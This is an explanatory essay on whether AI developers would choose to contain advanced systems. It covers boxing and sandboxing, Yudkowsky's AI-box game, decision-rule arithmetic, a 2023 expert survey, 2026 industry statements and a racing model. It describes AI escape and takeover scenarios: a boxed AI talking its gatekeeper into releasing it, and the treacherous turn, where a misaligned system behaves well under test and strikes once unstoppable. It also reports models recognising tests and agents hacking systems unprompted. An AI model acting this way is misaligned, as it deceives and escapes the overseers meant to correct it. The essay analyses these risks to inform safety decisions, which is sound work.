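# Would the developers of the first advanced AI systems choose to contain them?

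## What it means to contain an AI system

Containing an AI system means deliberately limiting what it can reach, who can use it and what it may do, because it might be dangerous. The limit may be physical, such as a computer without a network connection. It may also be a software setting that stops the system from sending e-mail or spending money, or a rule that only twenty named employees may give it instructions. People have proposed containment mainly for advanced AI systems, meaning systems capable enough across many fields to cause a catastrophe if they acted freely against human interests. Containment is meant to prevent loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop such a system.

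Nearly all of these proposals assume that someone wants to limit the system. In practice, that would be the developer, the organisation that trains it. Developers give something up by containing a system, since one that cannot reach the internet is usually less useful than one that can. Early writers on containment paid much less attention to whether developers would accept that loss than to whether the limits would work.

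Boxing is the strictest form of containment. The developer cuts the system off from networks and physical tools and lets only a few people communicate with it, through a narrow channel such as a text terminal. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a developer runs or tests a system, and software companies routinely use sandboxes for ordinary programs. Writers do not always distinguish these terms. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), a set of proposals for sandboxing software, treats boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses "containment" much more broadly. In an interview with Jamali (2023), *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says*, he described it as a standing ability to slow or stop any technology at any stage. By that definition,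 a moratorium on a whole line of research would count as containment. The debate about boxing concerns only the limits that a developer places on one particular system.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, gave this narrower sense a technical definition. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual term in the literature for a machine at or above human level in a wide variety of fields.) Containment has to stop the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keep the researchers' observations trustworthy during tests. Even a system with no network connection could mislead everyone who studies it if it can edit its own log files. The paper also distinguishes the container from the decision about how to use it: "The container provides the mechanism; developers will have to determine policy."

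### Alignment, monitoring and security

Alignment is the attempt to give a system the goals its developer intends, and a misaligned system pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals, puts alignment among "internal constraints" and containment among "external constraints", which people impose to limit the damage a system can do. Even a badly misaligned system can do little harm while those limits hold. An aligned system would not need them, but its developer has to know that it is aligned, and containment gives the developer time to find out. Suleyman (2025), by then chief executive of Microsoft AI, listed the two as separate aims when he described a superintelligence that would be "contained, value-aligned" and focused on human well-being.

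Monitoring means watching what a system does. A developer that records every command of a system with full internet access is monitoring it but hardly containing it. In practice, the two overlap. Babcock and colleagues wanted their container to include tripwires, automatic checks that limit a system as well as monitor it by shutting it down when it behaves wrongly.

Security against theft stops people from stealing a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. Containment instead keeps the system itself from getting out. Some measures, such as having fewer network connections, help with both, but a company can guard its weights well and still let the model act without restriction on the company's own machines. In January 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*,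 which treats theft, misuse by employees and a model's pursuit of unintended goals as separate risks.

Theft still matters to the choice, because a thief need not keep the developer's limits on the system. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He said that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect both their weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligent system while its abilities were still growing fast, and the companies would lose the option of slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong.

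### Four points of decision

A developer chooses whether to contain a model several times over the model's life, starting with the decision whether to train it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. So the people who run a leading developer treat not training a model as an option, at least if their competitors were bound too. METR advised developers to forecast what a future model will be able to do and avoid building one that their precautions cannot handle. The reason is that a company can end the risks from using a model by withdrawing it from the public or from its own staff, but once the weights exist, somebody may steal them even if nobody is running the model.

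If training goes ahead, the developer decides how isolated to keep the training and the tests that follow. Developers test a system to learn whether it is dangerous, but Babcock and colleagues pointed out that testing a capable enough system is itself dangerous. They added that the first system of human-level ability might emerge unexpectedly from a project with narrower aims, and so might run without the precautions people would have thought proper had they known. How much isolation to use depends on the burden it imposes, so they graded measures by that burden. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium measures noticeably slow the system or the work on it. Heavy measures severely hinder performance, development or usefulness, such as allowing a system to answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. They thought research in 2016 needed at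 most light measures, and that anything more was unlikely to be adopted. For systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves, they thought light measures would probably not be enough.

The next stage is internal use, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The company might use the system to write code or do research. The report points out that the most advanced systems will exist inside companies first, and that some may never leave. The internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get, and the company is likely to use it for its most valuable work, including developing further AI. Outsiders can see very little of this. METR complained that many companies' safety frameworks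 (their published rules on which model abilities trigger which precautions) concentrated on tests before public release, which come too late to catch problems during training or internal use.

Last, the developer decides who gets access to the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. With hosted access, outsiders send requests to computers that the developer controls, and the developer can cut them off. Restricted release gives access only to a chosen group. The least restrictive option is to publish the model's weights, which lets anyone run the model and can't be undone.

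A developer can be strict at one of these points and lax at another. For example, a hypothetical company trains a model called Heron because its leaders expect it to be only a little more capable than their last one. Testers spend six weeks with it in a sandbox without internet access and find that it is alarmingly good at breaking into computer networks. The leaders then decline to sell it to the public. Forty outside firms that defend networks get access under contract, and a newspaper reports that the company has locked its model away. Meanwhile, eight hundred of the company's own engineers use Heron every day. It writes code for the company's servers, starts experiments overnight and helps design its successor, and nobody reads most of what it changes.

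Whether Heron is contained depends on the danger being considered. The restricted release addresses much of the risk that a criminal would use Heron to attack a hospital. But if the concern is that Heron may be misaligned, the company has put it in about the worst possible place, on the machines where the company trains its next model. The leaders could also have done the reverse by selling Heron to the public as a hosted chat service with no access to tools and barring it from all work on its successor.

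### The history of the box

The best-known early treatment of boxing was a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, played in 2002. He was arguing with people who thought that sealed hardware and a single text channel would keep a superhuman machine harmless until its makers trusted it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would talk its gatekeeper into letting it out, and he offered to play the machine himself. He and the person playing the gatekeeper talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not agreed to release the "AI" by the end, Yudkowsky had to pay ten dollars in the March game and twenty in the July one.

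Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. He kept the transcripts secret because, as he explained in the e-mail *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he did not want readers to conclude that they themselves would have held firm. One sceptic, whom he quotes in *Shut up and do the impossible*, boasted of being able to type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the July game forbid this, since they require the gatekeeper to stay engaged in the conversation. According to the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*, he played three later games and lost two. Five games with secret transcripts and small stakes are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal".

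Philosophers and computer scientists then studied the idea more formally. In 2010 David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof singularity", in which people would create advanced systems inside a simulated world, watch them there, and let them out only after judging them safe. As Sotala and Yampolskiy recount, he saw that a perfect seal would make the system useless, because people must at least observe it to get anything from it, and observing it lets information out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered mixing in questions with known answers to catch it lying, wiping its memory after each run, and leaving tempting resources in forbidden places to see whether it would take them. They found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. Yampolskiy drew on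 older work in computer security to define the confinement problem as keeping a system in an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation. He suggested asking it only "safe questions" that a human could in principle have answered unaided, such as which of two candidate cancer treatments to try first.

In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy reported something like a consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones. In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), Turchin combined the known ideas into a model of the best possible confinement, but acknowledged that boxing is a poor solution by itself and worth having only as an additional measure.

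### Whether the box holds and whether anyone uses it

All of this work assumes that the developer has already decided to contain the system. This is true even of Yudkowsky's game, although it looks like a study of the decision to release. The gatekeeper starts out determined to refuse, and the game tests whether a conversation can change the gatekeeper's mind. The rules also give the gatekeeper sole power over release, whereas in a company the decision may involve managers, owners and customers. If they wanted the system released from the start, it would not need to persuade anyone.

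Sotala pointed out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that confinement assumes the people who build the system are motivated to keep it confined. He argued that confinement methods would not be enough even if everyone knew they worked, because some groups will have commercial or other reasons to release a system. One careful team's success also does limited good if another team later releases its own system. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) attributed the neglect of this problem to the standard story about AI risk, in which the developers want strict control and only the machine wants to escape.

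A containment design prevents harm only if developers use it, and the measures that make a design stronger tend to make the system inside it less useful, which gives developers less reason to adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very strict design holds 99 times in 100 and one developer in ten is willing to use it, while a looser design holds 80 times in 100 and seven developers in ten will use it. The strict design keeps about 10 per cent of systems contained and the looser one 56 per cent, so an engineer who compared only how well each design holds would pick the wrong one.

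In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that constraints make a system less useful, which makes it less likely that every developer will adopt them. They therefore favoured ready-made confinement software that is cheap and easy to use, for teams that unexpectedly develop dangerously capable systems and never planned to spend much on security. They worried, however, that such a team might run the software and assume it had done enough. Babcock and colleagues started from the same concern a year later. They judged the existing proposals too burdensome for competing projects to adopt and looked for lighter ones.

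A developer also has to keep choosing containment over time. Sotala describes a system that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk a job by going against it. The survey he wrote with Yampolskiy discusses a modest precedent, APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice. As doctors come to trust such a program, following its recommendations may become routine and challenging them difficult, until it in effect determines clinical decisions. In both cases the system gains influence even though nobody has removed a restriction or given it a new channel to the world.

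## The argument that developers who doubt the danger will not contain

A developer can trust its system from the first day, before the system has built up the kind of record that leads doctors to rely on a program like APACHE. Such a developer has little reason to build a container at all. Sotala made this point in 2016, in his list of ways a boxed system might end up free. He wrote that before a research team will keep a system confined, its members have to "take seriously the possibility of it being dangerous in the first place."

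Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Containment costs the developer money, time or useful work.
2. People pay a substantial cost to avert a danger only if they believe in the danger.
3. The people who decide may not believe in it when the decision comes.
4. Nothing else makes containment the default.

If all four premises are true, a developer may leave a dangerous system uncontained. They do not show that it will, because the third premise is only about what the people in charge may believe. How worrying the argument is depends largely on how likely those people are to doubt the danger, and also on when they change their minds. A chief executive can still keep the system in the sandbox if they become alarmed during testing, but can do almost nothing if this happens a month after publishing the weights.

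Sotala described two ways a developer might fail to believe that its system is dangerous. The first is to think the system too weak to be a threat. He observed that AI researchers in 2016 used no confinement safeguards and connected many systems directly to the internet, which he thought reasonable because those systems were nowhere near general intelligence. He hoped researchers would add safeguards once their systems seemed to be becoming more general, but he thought this would depend on the safety culture of the field and of the particular group. A team might also not notice when its system stops being harmless. Babcock and colleagues had the same worry about projects that reach human-level ability without aiming for it.

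In the second case, the developer agrees that a system with the wrong goals would be dangerous but thinks it has given this one the right goals. Sotala added that the developer might be right or wrong about this. If it is right, releasing the system does no harm of the kind that containment is meant to prevent. If it is wrong, the mistake may be hard to catch from inside the company, because the people best placed to judge the alignment work are often those who did it. Such a company could be the most safety-minded in the industry, and may have spent years and a great deal of money on alignment so that it could release a system.

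### How strong the belief has to be

Belief comes in degrees, and a simple decision rule gives a sense of how much of it containment requires. The rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A developer that looks only at its own expected losses should contain a system if

q × r × L > C

Here q is the developer's estimate of the probability that the system will cause a disaster if nobody contains it, and r is the share of that risk that containment would remove. L is the loss the developer itself would bear in a disaster, and C is the cost of containment, including lost sales and slower research.

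Suppose containment costs $2 billion and halves the risk of a disaster that would cost the developer $500 billion. Containment is then worth its cost to the developer if q, its estimate of the probability of disaster without containment, is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 500), or 0.8 per cent. If the developer counted the losses to everyone, and these were 100 times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.008 per cent.

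The two figures differ because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a disaster that kills ten thousand people would bankrupt it, one that kills ten million would cost it no more. So L stops growing at about the value of the company, while the harm to other people keeps growing. Suppose a developer's leaders correctly put q at 0.1 per cent. Containment would cost the company $2 billion and save it only $250 million in expected losses. By the rule, the leaders won't contain the system, even though containment would save the world $25 billion.

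The rule leaves out the fact that a company's leaders and their children would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. That should make leaders more careful than they would be if they considered only the company's finances. A chief executive who thinks about it is weighing a loss larger than the company's value, though probably still smaller than the loss to the whole world.

Changing the other numbers also moves the threshold a long way:

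| Case | C | r | L | Containment pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer counts its own losses | $2 billion | 0.5 | $500 billion | 0.8% |
| Developer counts everyone's losses | $2 billion | 0.5 | $50 trillion | 0.008% |
| Developer doubts that the container will hold | $2 billion | 0.05 | $500 billion | 8% |
| Cheap and weak container | $5 million | 0.1 | $500 billion | 0.01% |
| Small company with little to lose | $100 million | 0.5 | $1 billion | 20% |

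A developer may be very frightened of a system and still not contain it, because they doubt that containment would work. Many writers on boxing thought that no box would hold a superintelligent system. A leader who agrees with them will put r close to zero and see little point in paying for a box, however high q is. It would be sensible for such a leader not to train the system, but one who has already trained it may conclude that containment is a waste of money.

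The first premise is weak when containment takes little effort. If a measure takes about as much effort as installing a software library, refusing it makes sense only if the developer is almost certain that its system is harmless. The argument is therefore strongest for heavy measures, such as cutting a system off from the network or barring it from research, which are also the measures people have in mind for the most capable systems.

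Sotala's second kind of disbelief also fits the rule. Suppose a developer thinks a system with the wrong goals would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and is 97 per cent sure that its own system has the right ones. Then q is 0.6 per cent, just under the threshold in the first case. If the evidence supported only 80 per cent confidence, q should have been 4 per cent, five times the threshold. The developer took the danger seriously, and its only mistake was being too confident that it had given the system the right goals.

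### Containment for other reasons

Companies often restrict software that they don't think is dangerous. A bank keeps its payment program on a separate network because the program may have bugs and someone may try to steal from it. AI companies guard their weights because the weights are worth a lot of money, and many sell hosted access because that is how they charge for a model. So the fourth premise is partly false, because ordinary business reasons already lead to hosted access and a fair amount of security.

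Commercial incentives produce much less containment inside the company. A company that keeps its model from competitors for commercial reasons also has a commercial reason to give its own engineers access with as few obstacles as possible, since each one slows their work. Security departments mostly try to keep outsiders out, so a model that writes code on the company's servers at an authorised employee's request may pass every security check.

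Liability for damage might fill some of this gap. Sotala expected that the risk of an expensive malfunction would discourage large, established companies from putting AI systems in charge of their business, but that this would give start-ups an opening to try what their bigger rivals would not. Start-ups have less to lose. A court cannot take more than $1 billion from the small company in the table, because that is all it has, so its leaders need to see a 20 per cent chance of disaster before containment is worth the cost.

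Liability can even discourage a company from finding out whether its system is dangerous. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop where 21 experts discussed obstacles to good safety practice at AI companies. One obstacle they raised was that a company's records of risks it identified and disclosed could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. A lawyer worried about this might advise the company to look less closely for risks, which would lower the company's estimate of q without making anyone safer.

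The remaining reason such developers might contain a system is habit. Programmers routinely run untrusted code in sandboxes, and if they also isolated every new model until it had passed certain tests, nobody would need to fear a particular model for it to be contained. OpenAI's stated practice, however, favours release. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of how its thinking changed. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break. It now thinks this view led it to treat existing systems with a caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", and gives as an example its decision not to release GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and follows a principle of "iterative deployment", releasing systems and learning from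 each how to make the next one safe.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the new statement subtly tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He and the company disagreed about the burden of proof. Evidence about a new model is usually unclear, and a leader who isn't sure what to believe will release the model if that is the default.

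OpenAI has a reasonable case for its approach. A company that keeps all its systems isolated learns little about how people misuse them, and the systems benefit nobody. But the approach assumes that each failure will be small enough to learn from, and people who worry about catastrophe reject that assumption. So the fourth premise seems to hold up fairly well for strict isolation and limits on internal use, because neither security, liability nor custom reliably leads developers to adopt these measures.

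### Whether self-interest makes engineers careful

Some well-known sceptics about AI catastrophe think that predictions of it underrate engineers. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the disaster stories assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be stupid enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. He expected AI to develop gradually, like other technologies, with engineers testing each product before use and adjusting it for safety. Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers achieved through long refinement.

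This is a good objection to the second premise. Engineers don't have to believe a bridge will fall to test it, because testing is a normal part of building one. If AI developers have the same professional habits, they will take many precautions even without a theory of machine takeover. They also have selfish reasons to be careful, since a harmful product could ruin the company that sells it.

The habits work best against failures that engineers already know how to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that engineers had not known to look for. The company had given some of its staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. As Pinker would expect, the engineers had tested the model before use, and when it failed they paused access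 and studied the failures before anyone outside the company used it. But they found the failures during internal use, when a more dangerous system might already have done its damage.

Having a lot of money at stake does not guarantee care either. Sotala gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Financial firms kept trusting such software with enormous sums because the profits were large enough to justify the risk. One firm's accident is weak evidence about AI companies, but it does count against the idea that people with a lot to lose will always check.

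LeCun's position also illustrates the third premise. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In their view, evolution gave people that wish, and machines have no such history. Someone who holds this view has little reason to box a machine merely for being intelligent. LeCun argued this in public while he held a senior research post at Meta, one of the largest AI companies, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the final say there. So sceptics in positions of influence do exist. LeCun's reasons are serious, and if he is right, the containment he would leave out is unnecessary.

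### Whether accidents would create the belief

Even a sceptical leader might change his mind after a bad enough accident. If weaker systems cause visible but survivable trouble, developers will already be afraid by the time they build dangerous ones.

The events of 2026 give this objection some support. OpenAI's staff responded to the failures of their long-running model by writing new tests, improving its alignment and adding monitoring that followed its actions over a whole task, and then restored only limited access. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) appeared alongside coverage of AI agents that had hacked into systems without human direction. A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he had "become convinced" in the previous few months that the risks called for more prudence. At least one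 leader's belief in the danger therefore grew while accidents were in the news, though he may have had several reasons, certainly including the speed of progress.

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument against relying on this process in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a period of years in which AI systems gradually become more capable and also safer. Early driverless cars crash, and smarter ones crash less. People naturally conclude that smarter systems are safer. Those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and whole industries and careers depend on further progress. Then a developer builds a much more capable system and tests it in a sandbox, where it behaves very well.

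Bostrom argues that a developer can learn very little from good behaviour at this stage. A system with hostile goals and enough understanding of its situation would also behave well while it was weak, because misbehaving would get it shut down or changed. It would wait to misbehave until nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. More intelligence makes a system safer up to some level of ability but may make it more dangerous past that level, so a good record below the level gives false confidence about systems above it. In the decision rule, each year without an incident lowers the developer's q, although the true risk may be rising.

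The argument depends on a system being able to tell when people are testing it. In 2014 this ability was speculative. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told reporters that it had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon was describing only awareness, and a model can recognise a test without hiding anything. But once models can recognise tests, a developer can no longer assume that a model will act the same way when it thinks the stakes are real.

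Bostrom's story also depends on a good safety record, and the record in 2026 was not especially good. A company could still develop false confidence in a different way, if it repaired each failure and each repair made it more confident in its ability to fix problems. After the episode with its long-running model, OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

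David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response, but that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that one of his examples was the company's failure to keep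 its AI from going rogue during testing.

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot become a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

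Robinson blamed the sprint from one launch to the next and did not accuse his colleagues of disbelief. He called them smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". If he is right, accidents can convince many people at a company that the danger is real without changing how the company works. A company that expects to learn from its failures has to let some of them happen, and its leaders may keep doing so even after they come to fear what the next one could be.

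### What experts thought in 2023

The best survey on containment is now dated. Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts to take part between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made the subject famous, and 51 replied. Of these, 25 worked at what the survey called AGI labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. They asked respondents whether AGI labs should adopt each of 50 practices. One was to contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by boxing them or cutting them off from networks.

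| What the companies should do | Agreed | Disagreed | Number asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict how people use powerful models after release | 50 | 0 | 51 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 47 | 2 | 51 |
| Release powerful models in stages | 47 | 2 | 51 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 43 | 7 | 51 |
| Contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 41 | 3 | 51 |
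| Treat internal use much like outside use | 28 | 3 | 36 |
| Not release models far more capable than any existing one | 21 | 6 | 37 |

The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know. So about 80 per cent favoured containment, a large majority but smaller than those for many other practices. Support was also comparatively weak for treating internal use like outside use, and ordinary business reasons for containment are weakest when a system is used internally.

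On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from the companies gave containment an average of 1.25, and other respondents gave it 1.41. For pausing development, the averages were 1.36 and 1.91. With so few respondents, neither difference was statistically significant. Across all 50 practices, company respondents were more favourable than those from universities or civil society, so the survey gives no evidence that company staff were generally hostile to precautions.

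The containment item covers only models that are "sufficiently dangerous", so someone like LeCun could have agreed strongly with it without ever meeting a model he considered dangerous enough. The survey asked what companies should do with such a model, while the belief argument concerns whether their leaders will recognise that they have one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their abstract wording had probably raised agreement, and they did not ask people for their reasons. They also selected many of the participants because of the experts' work on safety and governance, so the sample leaned towards people who already took the subject seriously.

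### What leaders and staff said in 2026

By September 2026 the leaders of the largest companies were saying publicly that they believed in the danger. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him on social media. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

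Coxon had resigned four days before the essay appeared. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote on X that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone within this decade. He said that executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press but told him privately that they were afraid. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both men, along with Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). Marks wrote that,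 in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Hubinger was speaking for himself, and his figure is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that other researchers give figures of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more. The spread is a reason to distrust any single number, but less of a reason to dismiss them all, since even a tenth of Hubinger's estimate would be an extraordinary risk for researchers to see in their own work.

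Some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit them as market leaders. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt, and the fact that he gave up his equity to leave Anthropic supports him a little. The leaders' statements are harder to judge, because a company gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting the agreement into practice would be harder than reaching it. Altman has also not always sounded worried. Tech Brew reported that he told *The New Yorker* his "vibes" were out of step with much traditional thinking about AI safety.

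Even allowing for all this, the simplest version of the third premise looks wrong for the leading American companies in late 2026. At least in public, their leaders treat the danger as real, not as science fiction. A narrower version still stands, because containing a system requires believing that this particular system may be dangerous, and someone can be very worried about AI while thinking that the current model is safe. Hubinger himself made this distinction. As quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from systems that improve themselves.

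Suppose that ten companies each release ten major systems over a decade, all equally likely to cause a catastrophe. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over the decade then comes to about 0.1 per cent for each system. That is well below the 0.8 per cent at which the decision rule favoured containment in the first example, so a leader who shared Hubinger's estimate could go through the decade without finding one system worth containing. Hubinger, however, thinks nearly all of the risk would come from later systems, and a developer would have to recognise the first of those before using it. A leader who had found the previous nine models harmless would be in much the position that Bostrom described.

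### Whose belief decides

The engineers who work with a company's model every day may be frightened of it while the chief executive is calm, or the reverse. The leaders' view matters more for containment because the chief executive and the board set the launch date, decide how much computing power goes to safety work and approve the rules on who may use the model. If they are not worried, they will release it. A frightened engineer can write a memo, refuse to take part or talk to a journalist, but usually cannot take the model off the company's servers. Staff have some power as a group, since a company that lost most of its researchers would struggle to build anything, but many of them would have to act together to stop a launch that only a few people may need to approve.

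Safety teams at OpenAI have had little security, and The Next Web lists several that the company has closed. It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The number of worried people a company employs is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. These closures do not prove that OpenAI's leaders had stopped caring about the teams' work, since companies also reorganise for ordinary reasons.

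For this reason Marks's remark about seniority, if true, matters more than Hubinger's percentage. Marks described nearly the opposite of the usual fear, which is that anxious researchers work for complacent bosses. But he gave no figures, and his impression of senior staff may not apply equally to every company or to the investors and directors above them.

Resignations can spread belief in the danger. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views and probably did more to spread that belief than anything he could have said in a meeting at Anthropic. But each resignation also removes a worried person from the company. Robinson, for example, will not write the safety report for OpenAI's next launch. Whoever replaces an employee who resigns may be less troubled by the work.

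Coxon's account of his former colleagues does not fit this argument well. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought their researchers saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

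## Why competition can stop a developer who believes in the danger

The situation Coxon described is a race, in which finishing first is worth so much that every developer has some temptation to spend less on safety. A developer in a race may leave its system uncontained even if its leaders are afraid of it.

Competition changes both sides of the decision rule q × r × L > C. In the first example, containment cost $2 billion and was worthwhile if the probability of disaster was above 0.8 per cent. Suppose containment also delays the company's next model by four months, which lowers the company's chance of winning a $400 billion market by ten percentage points. The expected cost rises by $40 billion, and the threshold rises to 16.8 per cent. The benefit may shrink too, because a rival's uncontained system could cause the same disaster anyway. If that halves the loss containment averts, the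 threshold doubles to about 34 per cent. With these invented numbers, the company's leaders could put the chance of disaster at one in four and still decide not to contain the system.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Containment would count towards s, since a team that keeps its system out of its own research moves more slowly.

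A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if another team's project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The paper calls e "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can accept defeat, in which case the leader's project succeeds with probability s and the follower expects (1 − e)s. Or it can overtake the leader by making up the gap, which means dropping its own safety to just below s − d. That is then the probability that its project succeeds, and so also its expected payoff. Overtaking pays if

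s − d > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > d/e.

If the leader's safety is above d/e, the follower therefore undercuts it. The leader then cuts its safety a little, the follower cuts again, and this continues until the leader reaches d/e, where the follower no longer gains by cutting. The leader has no reason to go lower, because that would only make its project more likely to fail. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader settles at the smaller of 1 and d/e, which is the paper's formula.

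Take d = 0.2 and e = 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower would expect 0.3 by waiting and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.4 it expects 0.2 either way. The leader stops there, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Other values give very different results:

| Leader's advantage (d) | Disaster if e = 0.2 | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
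| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

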